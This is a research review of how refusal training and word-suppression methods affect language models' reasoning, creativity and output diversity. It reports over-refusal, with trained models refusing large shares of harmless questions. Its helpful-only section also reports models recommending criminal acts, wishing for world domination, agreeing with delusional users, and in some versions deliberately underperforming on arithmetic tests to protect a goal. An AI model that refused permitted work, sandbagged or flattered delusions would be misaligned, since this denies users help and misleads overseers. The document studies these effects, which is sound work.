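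Plain token banning blocks the first token of each pattern. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "catatonic" removes every word that starts with the token "cat". The paper's backtracking sampler waits until the whole pattern has appeared, then returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. It can also apply a soft ban, which makes a pattern less likely without forbidding it. In one example, a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99. The ban divides this by 100, to about 0.01, but the sampler still keeps "Tapestry" because the next-best word, "Mural", has a probability of only 0.0005.

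The other two methods train the suppression into the model's weights, using points in a story where a banned pattern was about to begin. The researchers' own method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), lowers the score of the token that starts the pattern and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as other names in place of "Elara". FTPO keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values and stops raising an alternative once its score exceeds the banned token's by a set margin. The second method, DPO, trains on the same points but uses one preferred alternative at a time and has no such limits.

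GPT-5 scored the resulting stories out of 100. The unmodified model scored 67.8.

| Method | Patterns on list | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking sampler | 2,000–8,000 | 100% | Above 67.8 (plotted only) |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 |
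| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 |
| Token banning | 8,000 | Plotted only | 28 |

The paper puts DPO's loss of quality at "6–15 points" in one place and 15% in another. Neither figure matches its table of results, which shows losses of 4.8, 9.6 and 13.2 points, or 7%, 14% and 19% of the original score. The headline figure of 90% suppression for FTPO holds for the two shorter lists but not for the longest. The claim that FTPO maintains or improves general ability is also slightly overstated. With the shortest list, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%, though it did not fall with the longest list.

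DPO can do less damage than these results show. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, Paech and colleagues strengthened the setting that keeps a DPO-trained model close to its original version. The loss of quality fell below 1%, but suppression also fell, to 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. When they disabled FTPO's stopping margin, suppression rose to 98.2% but quality collapsed to 19.6. With both methods, the damage depended heavily on how far training moved the model, as the theories about the size of an intervention would predict.

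The sampler gives the best results, but it cut text generation speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with a list of 8,000. The researchers consider these lists far longer than most users would need.

The quality scores show that the stories remained competent, but they are much weaker evidence about creativity. GPT-5 rated spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, but not originality. Paech and colleagues call for human readers to repeat the test. They also show that the FTPO-trained Gemma's overused phrases were closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's were. But the method trained the model to avoid overused phrases, so this result could have occurred even if the plots stayed the same.

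Vocabulary variety is also inconclusive, and is mainly useful for spotting damage. FTPO kept it within about 5% of the original level, while DPO reduced it to between 74% and 91% of that level. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 newer models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. Every model had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every category. In a typical model, "delve" and "tapestry" were also no more common than in human writing. Fiction may differ, but this suggests that lists of clichés need regular updates.

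### Forbidding the previous solution

If constraints help creativity, banning a familiar method, and not just clichéd wording, might produce something more original. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* with a procedure they call denial prompting. GPT-4 solved a programming problem and identified the techniques in its solution, such as a "for" loop. The researchers then forbade one of those techniques and asked for another solution, repeating the process up to five times.

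The study used 199 of the easiest problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and compared the model's techniques with those in 30 correct human solutions to each problem. A technique counted as new if none of the 30 contained it. The combined score in the table is the average share of a solution's techniques that were new, and any solution that was wrong or broke a ban counted as zero.

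| Number of bans | Correct and obeyed every ban | Share of techniques that were new | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 15.3% | 0% |

The share of new techniques more than tripled, but much of the increase came from programs that did not work. By the fourth ban, no solution was both correct and within the rules. A single ban gave the best combined score, but it led by only 0.4 points, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

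The results are more encouraging among successful solutions alone, where the average share of new techniques rises from about 6% with no ban to 17% with one and 25% with two. This share is the combined score divided by the success rate. It is the comparison that matters for creativity because it holds correctness fixed. But it is based on roughly 32, 16 and 7 solutions, and the problems that GPT-4 could still solve after a ban may have been those with more possible approaches. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one that struggles less with such easy problems could give a different result.

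Lu and colleagues always banned something the model had just done. Other bans rule out options that the model does not habitually choose. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* compared ten prompts that asked models for unusual uses of an object.

 In that 2026 comparison, the prompt that forbade titles and colons produced less varied and less distinctive ideas than any of the others.

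### From forbidden words to harmful intent

How much a word ban lowers writing quality depends heavily on how researchers impose it. When they suppressed the same list of 8,000 patterns in Gemma, its writing quality score stayed at 67.5 under FTPO but fell to 28 under token banning. A drop in quality after one kind of suppression is therefore weak evidence about suppression in general. But even the least damaging of these methods solves an easier problem than suppressing harmful text.

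Harmful intent can be expressed without particular words. In the game Taboo, players must convey an idea without its usual vocabulary, and people succeeded with 85% of their written descriptions. A model that cannot write "knife" can likewise use "blade" in instructions for a stabbing. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a milder case in a companion chatbot whose instructions forbade poetic language and named specific words. Per character, the chatbot used those words 9 to 15 times less often than in another set of its texts, to which the ban did not apply. But the poetic style partly survived. For instance, words related to sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages the chatbot initiated and 3.5% of the users' messages.

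Word bans also block harmless text. In the Taboo study, one card forbade an Italian phrase containing the words for "for" and "the", so blocking tokens in advance ruled out 2,171 of them, including common prepositions. Checking for whole phrases avoids this, but it still blocks the novelist's monologue along with real threats. Röttger and colleagues suspected lexical overfitting in Llama 2, which would amount to a word ban that the model had learned by accident.

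Clichés have easy substitutes. Replacing "Elara" with "Nadia" does a story no harm, and FTPO can train a model to make that change at a single token. No safe answer to a request for help with a poisoning is equally useful to the poisoner. The developer wants a different response altogether, and the model must judge the whole request to know when to give it. FTPO's small losses therefore do not show that refusal training does little damage. Nor do DPO's losses show that refusal training does a lot, because the experiment used DPO to suppress the model's favourite tokens one at a time, while refusal training normally uses complete answers.

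Rana's finding that naming a word can backfire applies most directly to safety instructions that list forbidden words. Many instructions instead name a category, as Llama 2's system prompt did with "harmful" and "unethical". Rana suggests that naming a category could avoid some failures but did not test this idea. Mann and colleagues caution that "do not mention X" differs from deployed systems' content policies, which often require judging whether a response is appropriate.

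## Experiments that add or remove refusal training

The most direct way to measure how much refusal training reduces a model's abilities is to test a finished model before and after training it to refuse. Reasoning models suit this experiment because many open ones have had little safety training, and their main strength is solving problems with checkable answers, which makes a loss easy to detect. Researchers have also done the reverse, training models to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

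### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1, LIMO and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. All three began as the same Qwen model, which their developers trained on different sets of worked solutions. This training made the models better at hard problems but less safe. Of 1,000 harmful questions, the original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% and s1.1 to 60.4%.

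Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 refusals from one of two data sets. Every example in DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, has the same chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. SafeChain has chains of thought written by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which run to several paragraphs and discuss the particular request. The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

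| Model | Before: GPQA / harmful | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% / 60.4% | 35.4% / 0.8% | 51.5% / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% / 50.7% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 54.6% / 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% / 29.5% | 34.9% / 1.2% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

The researchers also gave s1.1 two mathematics tests. Its average over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after DirectRefusal and to 56.3% after SafeChain. The original Qwen model averaged 40.8%, so training on a thousand short refusals lowered s1.1's average by more than reasoning training had raised it.

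SafeChain reduced reasoning accuracy less, but it also suppressed fewer harmful answers. It roughly halved s1.1's harmful answers and did not reduce LIMO's. Stronger suppression may reduce reasoning more, or the results may reflect the length, variety and author of the training text, which differ between the two data sets. The DeepSeek model lost only one point of accuracy from SafeChain, and Huang and colleagues conjectured that text from a closely related model reduces accuracy less. However, the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers fell by less than nine points, so weak suppression could also explain the small loss.

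The experiment has no matched control trained on harmless examples. A model trained on 1,000 harmless questions with one-sentence reasoning chains might also lose the ability to reason at length, so the results do not show that learning to refuse caused the damage.

### The same refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, addressed this question by changing the wording of the refusals while keeping their content. Their method, DGR, has three steps:

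1. Take an existing safety example, which consists of a request, a chain of thought and an answer. Ask the model that will receive the training to express the chain and the answer in its own words.
2. Discard a rewritten passage if it runs past 5,000 tokens or talks about the task of rewriting, and put the original passage back.
3. Fine-tune the model on the resulting examples, with the same settings as for the original data.

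The changes could be slight, as when "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." Xie and colleagues applied the method to DirectRefusal and to two other sets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Most of their experiments used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*. They averaged its accuracy over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and its safety over three sets of harmful requests.

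| Training data for s1.1-7B | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original wording | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning score fell by 39.3 points when the refusals had their original wording and by 9.1 points when they were reworded. Both versions taught the model to refuse the same requests, so about three-quarters of the loss came from how the refusals were written. The effect was especially large on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 81.4% to 10.2% with the original wording and to 65.6% with the new wording.

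The likely explanation is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar text changes a model more than fine-tuning on familiar text. Supervised fine-tuning makes each token in the example answer more probable by pushing up its score. The strength of the push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. For example, suppose a model would choose "For" as the next word 90% of the time and "Regrettably" 1% of the time. An example answer containing "For" would push with a strength of 0.1, compared with 0.99 for one containing "Regrettably". A refusal in another model's style contains more of these improbable words, so learning it moves the weights further, and some of that movement teaches the other model's style rather than how to refuse. Larger departures from the original model also did more damage in the steering and word-ban experiments.

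The remaining loss of 9.1 points is substantial, and rewording also made the model less safe. On WildJailbreak, a set of 250 requests that includes disguised attempts to get around a model's refusals, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.2% to 8.8%. Rewording STAR-1 and R1-ACT caused almost no loss of safety on average, but the reworded versions still lowered the model's reasoning score by 13.7 and 15.5 points. Some of the remaining loss in reasoning may come from learning to refuse, and some from text that still differs from what the model would write unprompted.

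### Unfamiliar text or repeated text

Rewording DirectRefusal changed its familiarity and presumably also its variety. The original data used the same sentence as the model's entire chain of thought in all 1,000 examples, while the new data presumably contained many variations on it. A model trained on the same sentence in every example may learn to write it in response to any prompt, including a mathematics problem.

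Xie and colleagues found signs of this. They compared the model's answers to mathematics problems before and after training to measure how far training had shifted it. The answers had few words in common, which they attributed to the trained models repeating stock sentences from their safety data. A refusal scores zero on a mathematics test, and they did not count refusals separately, so some of the measured loss in reasoning may be due to over-refusal.

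The differences among the three data sets also suggest repetition matters. R1-ACT ends the chain of thought for every harmful request with the same statement that no further consideration is necessary. Rewording recovered 77% of the lost reasoning for DirectRefusal and 58% for R1-ACT, but only 20% for STAR-1, which has long, varied chains from DeepSeek-R1 with no fixed sentence. On MMLU-Pro, the largest of the four tests, the reworded STAR-1 data did worse than the original. Rewording should have helped STAR-1 much more if unfamiliar authorship were the whole problem.

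STAR-1 may already have been closer to s1.1-7B's own style. The rewriting may also have worked badly. In the published example, the model turned a discursive chain of reasoning into brief notes labelled "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan", which don't resemble the way a reasoning model works through a problem.

Two further experiments varied the amount of unfamiliar text. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the number at 600 and raised the reworded share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The more accurate models also gave mathematics answers closer to those of the original model. This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that refuses to solve an equation will score badly on both similarity and accuracy. Accuracy after training on 600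 original examples was 16.4% in the first experiment and 29.0% in the second, and the paper does not explain the gap. A difference of 12.6 points between apparently identical conditions makes the smaller effects in the study, such as STAR-1's gain of 3.4 points, hard to trust.

A cleaner test would have two models each write an equally varied set of refusals and then train each model on both sets, so that only familiarity would differ. *ThinkSafe* (2026) came close to this design. It generated safety data with Qwen3-1.7B and with a DeepSeek model of similar size, and used each set to train the other model. It also measured how improbable the safety data was under the model being trained. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, summarize the main result as a smaller safety tax when a model learns from its own text.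 But the smallest Qwen3 model still lost reasoning ability, whether it learned from its own refusals or from those of larger models in the same family.

Unfamiliar text therefore probably causes part of the tax, and repetition also contributes to the damage from DirectRefusal. This makes the 39-point loss a poor estimate of how much capability a model loses by learning to refuse.

### Ten examples

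Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each data set. Average safety rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. Ten examples can't teach a model which of thousands of possible requests are dangerous, so it must already have been able to recognize many of them, and the examples taught it to refuse them. On this view, most of a large safety set is unnecessary for teaching basic refusal, and each further example could change the model's style.

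The models trained on ten examples did not distinguish well between harmful and harmless requests, though. The untrained model refused none of the harmless questions in XSTest, the over-refusal test. After ten examples, it refused 48.2% with DirectRefusal, 69.8% with STAR-1 and 56.2% with R1-ACT. A model that refuses nearly anything alarming will look very safe when tested only on harmful requests.

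More examples reduced over-refusal only when they included harmless requests that were answered. After training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, the model still refused 50.2% of the harmless questions, compared with 18.8% after training on the full R1-ACT set. The full set includes 100 harmless requests, each with a chain of thought that identifies the request as harmless, followed by an answer. The ten R1-ACT examples in the small experiment were all harmful requests, so none of them showed a decision to help.

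The paper reports no reasoning scores for the models trained on ten examples. They might have kept nearly all their ability, since training on 100 examples did much less damage than training on 600, but this is a guess.

### How far the result extends

Xie and colleagues also tested the rewording on a larger model, s1.1-32B. They repeated the DirectRefusal experiment, with a short competition mathematics test in place of MMLU-Pro. With the original wording, the average reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0%, and safety was 97.0%. With the new wording, the reasoning score fell to 60.1%, and safety was 93.9%. The pattern is the same as in the smaller model, but both models come from one family and are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

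The researchers allowed each model 5,000 tokens for its chain of thought and answer together, and marked any answer not finished by then as wrong. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The token limit could explain much of this gap, because it cuts off long chains. It probably does not explain the collapse after DirectRefusal, because training on a one-sentence chain makes answers shorter, and a higher limit might show a larger loss. The comparisons between reworded and original STAR-1 data are less reliable, because rewording seems to have shortened the chains, which made them less likely to hit the limit.

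Some of the loss may also depend on how intensively developers train the model. Xie and colleagues tested QLoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With reworded DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B reached 98.7% safety and 59.2% reasoning accuracy, slightly above its starting accuracy. This is the study's clearest case of a model learning to refuse without a measured loss in reasoning. However, it can't be fairly compared with the original wording, because the QLoRA model trained on the original data had exactly the same safety scores as the untrained model on all three sets, which suggests that the training had almost no effect. Unfamiliar text should have changed the weights more, so something may have gone wrong in that run.

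All these results come from supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. Fu and colleagues argue that fixed examples cause part of the safety tax even when the model wrote them itself. Fine-tuning trains the model to continue a text chosen in advance, and every token in that text counts equally. But whether the model refuses is determined early in the answer. When Fu and colleagues compared a model with the same model given a safety instruction, the two differed most in the first ten tokens of the answer and much less after the thirtieth. The largest differences involved words such as "Sure" and "Certainly". Training on a complete refusal is therefore mostly training on tokens that have little bearing on whether the model refuses.

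In their alternative, the model writes its own answer to each request during training. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given a safety instruction, computes probabilities for every next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Where the two already agree, training changes almost nothing. For harmless requests, the copy is given an instruction to be helpful instead. The safety instruction has to be effective, so the researchers tried 30 versions and chose the one that most often turned the copy's unsafe answers into safe ones.

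Fu and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning on another model's refusals and with fine-tuning on the model's own refusals. They used requests from the same source and tested five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They report that the method balanced safety and reasoning better than either kind of fine-tuning, with the largest improvements in the smallest models. This supports the idea that training should stay close to what a model already does. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of fixed text, because the new method also supplies a probability for every possible token, which is much richer feedback than a single correct token.

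Reinforcement learning also lets a model write its own answers, but it can still reduce reasoning ability. Latif and colleagues tried two ways of making VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, reduced its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from 93.0% to 88.0%, with no clear gain in safety. The other method repeatedly made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored their answers, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies, while also pulling the weights back towards their starting values. It reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, and mathematics accuracy fell by only one problem, to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, accuracy was 91.5% and the safety gain was too small to be certain.

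These results fit the view that small, restrained changes preserve ability. The comparison between the two methods is uncontrolled, since GRPO used 1,000 training requests and the other method used 30. Latif and colleagues also trained each version only once and did not test whether the safer model refused harmless requests too.

Commercial developers would not normally train a model on refusals alone. The Olmo 3 recipe, for instance, contains far more ordinary examples than safety ones, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced InstructGPT's performance losses by mixing in ordinary text. Experiments with a final training stage made up almost entirely of refusals therefore probably overstate the loss in released models.

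### Training on the reasons for a refusal

The stock sentences in DirectRefusal and R1-ACT seem to encourage over-refusal as well as poor reasoning. *Refuse without Refusal* tested this directly by separating refusals into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request," and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request.

The researchers trained four base models, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Another model edited the answers to the harmful requests to include the statement, the rationale or both, and to put the statement in different places. The requests and training settings stayed the same, so differences between the trained models should come from the answers. The table shows how often two of the models complied. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so higher compliance is better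 on both. MaliciousInstruct contains harmful requests, so lower compliance is better.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest | Llama: OKTest | Llama: MaliciousInstruct | Mistral 7B: XSTest | Mistral: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 54% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
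| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the request | 80% | 72% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Removing the refusal statement raised Llama's compliance with XSTest's harmless questions from 39% to 71%. The judge did not count partial refusals or overly cautious replies as compliance, so the gain does not come from replacing refusals with lectures. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct's harmful requests rose slightly, from 2% to 6%. On four sets of disguised harmful requests, average compliance was 21% with the statement and 20% without it.

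A model trained only on rationales still declines harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, Llama trained this way replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions. It did explain how to blow up a balloon, which the version trained on complete refusals declined to do.

A fixed opening increases over-refusal even when it doesn't contain a refusal. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%. The model had probably learned to start its reply this way whenever a request looked alarming, and in its training data this opening was always followed by reasons to decline. Compliance was 55% with fifteen differently worded refusal statements, which was higher than with one repeated statement. This fits the suspicion that repetition causes some of DirectRefusal's damage, although these experiments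 measured over-refusal and not reasoning.

The researchers also looked for the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues had proposed. They made five versions of the training data, and in each they added a refusal statement only to requests containing a particular word, such as "shoot" or "steal". They then asked 50 harmless questions about each word. Adding the statement to requests that contained "shoot" reduced compliance with harmless questions about shooting from 88% to 72%. For "steal", compliance fell from 64% to 52%. Models can learn to associate a refusal with a single word. The effect sometimes extended to other topics, as compliance with questions about money fell from 60% to 42% or lower in all five versions, including the four that had nothing to do with money.

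General ability hardly depended on which parts of the refusals the models were trained on. Across six tests, Llama averaged 54.1% with the complete refusals and 53.3% with rationales alone, while Mistral averaged 47.1% and 47.7%. Some individual scores changed more, such as on MMLU, where Llama lost 5.8 points without the refusal statement and Mistral gained 4.3, which looks like noise. All these models received some kind of safety training, so the scores do not measure its total effect on general ability.

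These results suggest that models' refusals to write violent fiction are partly an unintended result of how developers write training examples. However, the researchers tested only short questions, on models with fewer than 80 billion parameters. Developers can also train models to give as much help as is safe, an approach called safe completions.

### Own words do not prevent over-refusal

Training a model on refusals in its own wording seems to protect its reasoning better than it prevents over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on refusals it had written itself. They wanted it to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. After training, the model refused 84.8% of the manipulative requests, up from 9.5%, and its share of unsafe answers to three general sets of harmful requests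 fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 2%, so much of its apparent safety may have been indiscriminate refusal.

The same researchers reduced over-refusal by adding harmless requests with helpful answers. The over-refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% when another model had written those answers and 5.2% when Qwen had written them. Familiar text thus helped here too, but in the helpful answers rather than in the refusals.

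Training on pairs of similar requests also helped. In each pair, one request called for manipulation and the other asked something legitimate about the same subject. In new pairs, the training reduced false refusals of the legitimate requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the manipulative ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. López-Ávila and colleagues note that their data sets are not perfectly matched, so something other than the intended change may have contributed to the gains. They did not test the approach on fiction, but it could in principle be applied there by pairing a request for a murderer's monologue with a request for a real threat.

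### Models trained to comply with everything

If refusal training suppresses useful abilities, removing it might restore them. Some developers train "helpful-only" models to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. Safety researchers use these models to find out what a model could do if someone misused it, because they can't measure a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 project in a research programme supported by Anthropic, examined how this training changes models beyond making them comply.

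The researchers tested five existing helpful-only models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two models based on Qwen. Removing refusals also changed other behavior. Jinx, one of the Qwen models, often misbehaved in response to harmless questions, recommending dangerous or criminal acts and expressing a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the models also agreed with users who described delusions.

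The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. When it complied and the user then asked about its answer, it often expressed regret, as did Jinx. Most of the models kept complying with harmful requests even when given a standing instruction to refuse them, although they could follow other instructions. Training had changed their usual response but had not given them a consistent rule about when to comply.

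The developers of the existing models had not published their methods, so the researchers also trained their own models, which developed many of the same problems. They also trained control models, which *Safety Tax* lacks, replacing the examples of harmful compliance with an equal amount of harmless data. The control models still refused most harmful requests and showed no serious misbehaviour, so the problems did not come from additional fine-tuning alone.

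The result supports the idea in Anthropic's constitution that training on narrow behaviour can change a model's broader character. It does not show that refusal training has an equally broad effect in the opposite direction. Unlike a base model learning to refuse, a model that already refuses has to overturn an established habit when it learns to comply. Some base models also refused harmful requests after being trained to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics examples, so a model can refuse even when its developers leave out refusal examples.

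Helpful-only models also wrote with less warmth. In one test, a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked an unrelated question. The original models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only versions answered without mentioning the user's situation. Instructing the models to be compassionate partly restored the sympathy, so at least some of the change was in their default behavior rather than their ability.

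The researchers reduced several of these problems with character training, which taught the models a written description of a consistent helpful-only character. Compared with models trained simply to comply, these models misbehaved less in response to harmless questions, rarely expressed regret, and were better at following an instruction to refuse. They still often agreed with delusional users. Some versions also deliberately did badly on arithmetic tests when they had information that a high score would interfere with a goal. The side effects of both adding and removing refusals therefore depend heavily on the method.

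A helpful-only model would probably write the novelist's monologue on request. But the researchers did not assess how good or original such writing was, or measure creativity in any other way, so their results cannot show that removing refusals restores it. The change in warmth is also ambiguous for fiction, because a colder model might write a more convincing murderer but a less convincing grieving widow.

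## Comparisons of base and aligned models

Most researchers who measure lost creativity compare a base model with the aligned model built from it. These comparisons are the usual evidence that alignment makes language models less creative, and many show a large drop in variety. The cause of the drop is less clear, because refusal training is only one of many differences between the two models.

### The Llama 2 experiments

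*Creativity Has Left the Chat: The Price of Debiasing Language Models* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Mohammadi defined creativity as variety in wording and meaning, so the experiments measured output diversity, not originality or quality.

In one experiment, a base model and a chat model each invented 100 customers, one at a time, and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The chat model's customers were nearly all women, were all aged 28 to 35, and included only three nationalities and six of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and included all 16 types. The base model was also biased, since about 80% of its customers were men. Its reviews included complaints, while the chat model's were almost all enthusiastic and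 often repeated whole sentences.

Mohammadi also had each model continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. On a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary, the average similarity between two continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. When plotted by meaning, the chat model's continuations formed four separate clusters. Mohammadi then edited one of these continuations to say that Hopper "was not" and had the chat model finish it. The model produced a few improbable words that fit the "not", then returned to one of its usual descriptions. Mohammadi compares these descriptions to "attractors", the states to which a physical system returns after a disturbance. The base model had no such attractors even at a low temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random. This suggests that alignment did more than reduce randomness.

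The most quoted figure concerns token entropy, which measures how undecided a model is about the next token. For each token in a story about a startup's chief executive, Mohammadi took the five most probable candidates and calculated

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is a candidate's probability. H is 0 if the model is certain and 2.32 if all five candidates are equally likely. The average was 1.48 for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, roughly the difference between choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens and choosing among 1.9.

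Lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean fewer ideas. A base model could continue "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" as a news article, a novel or a school exercise, and some of its entropy comes from uncertainty about which kind of text it is continuing. An aligned model has little of this uncertainty. Mohammadi also gave the chat model plain text in the Hopper and startup experiments, without the conversation format used in its chat training. All the results come from one pair of models, so they can't show which part of Meta's training made the difference.

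### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares several ways of aligning the same base model, Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The aligned versions are Meta's own Instruct model and three models trained with Tulu 3, an open recipe that consists of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models slightly favoured 7, as people do, but came far closer to an even spread than the aligned models. Meta's Instruct model answered 7 most of the time. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the aligned models used the numbers more evenly, largely because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 would have no repeats.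 For every aligned model, the most common result was a sequence with no repeats.

Being predictable is a disadvantage in some games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that used each model's probabilities to counter its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds each model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
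|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best at both games, although they were not very random. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their favourite move a probability of about one half, when the ideal was one third. The aligned models were sometimes much more predictable, especially after a win or a tie.

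West and Potts also had people judge poems in a small contest. The base models wrote the most original poems in every comparison, while alignment seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original. This is better evidence about creativity than a diversity score, because people assessed originality directly. But such a small contest gives only a rough idea of how much originality was lost, and many readers might prefer the more pleasant poems.

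The number and game tasks give more precise results but are less like creative writing. A novelist may want the murderer's identity to surprise readers, but choosing words at random would not achieve that. The tasks also contain nothing harmful, so if safety training caused the loss, it affected output that Meta was not trying to suppress.

### How to count distinct answers

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions, ten times each. The base model gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, compared with 3.58 for the instruct model. All ten answers were effectively the same for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruct model.

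To identify distinct answers, Liu's program compares the overlapping pairs of characters in each. It divides the number of pairs two answers share by the number that occur in either, and groups the answers together if the result is at least 0.4. Suppose the question is where a treaty was signed. "Paris" contains four pairs (Pa, ar, ri and is), and "in Paris" contains the same four plus three more. The overlap is 4/7, or 0.57, so the two count as one answer. "The French capital" shares no pairs with "Paris", so it counts as a different answer even though it means the same thing.

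The result depends heavily on how the answers are compared. An aligned model's ten answers formed a single group for 40% of the full set of 790 questions when Liu compared characters, and for 79% when Liu compared vectors representing meaning. Answer length may also matter, but Liu's figures conflict. In a test on 50 questions, the share whose answers formed a single group fell from 32% to 8% as the maximum length rose from 40 to 200 tokens, while the paper's abstract gives 33.5% at 200 tokens for a set of 200 questions.

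The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, so some of the similarity between answers is welcome, but Liu is concerned that it hides mistakes. Some error-detection methods ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between its answers as a sign of doubt. A model that repeats the same wrong answer therefore appears certain. These methods did no better than chance on questions whose answers all fell into a single group, so for error detection, the loss of variety is also a loss of capability.

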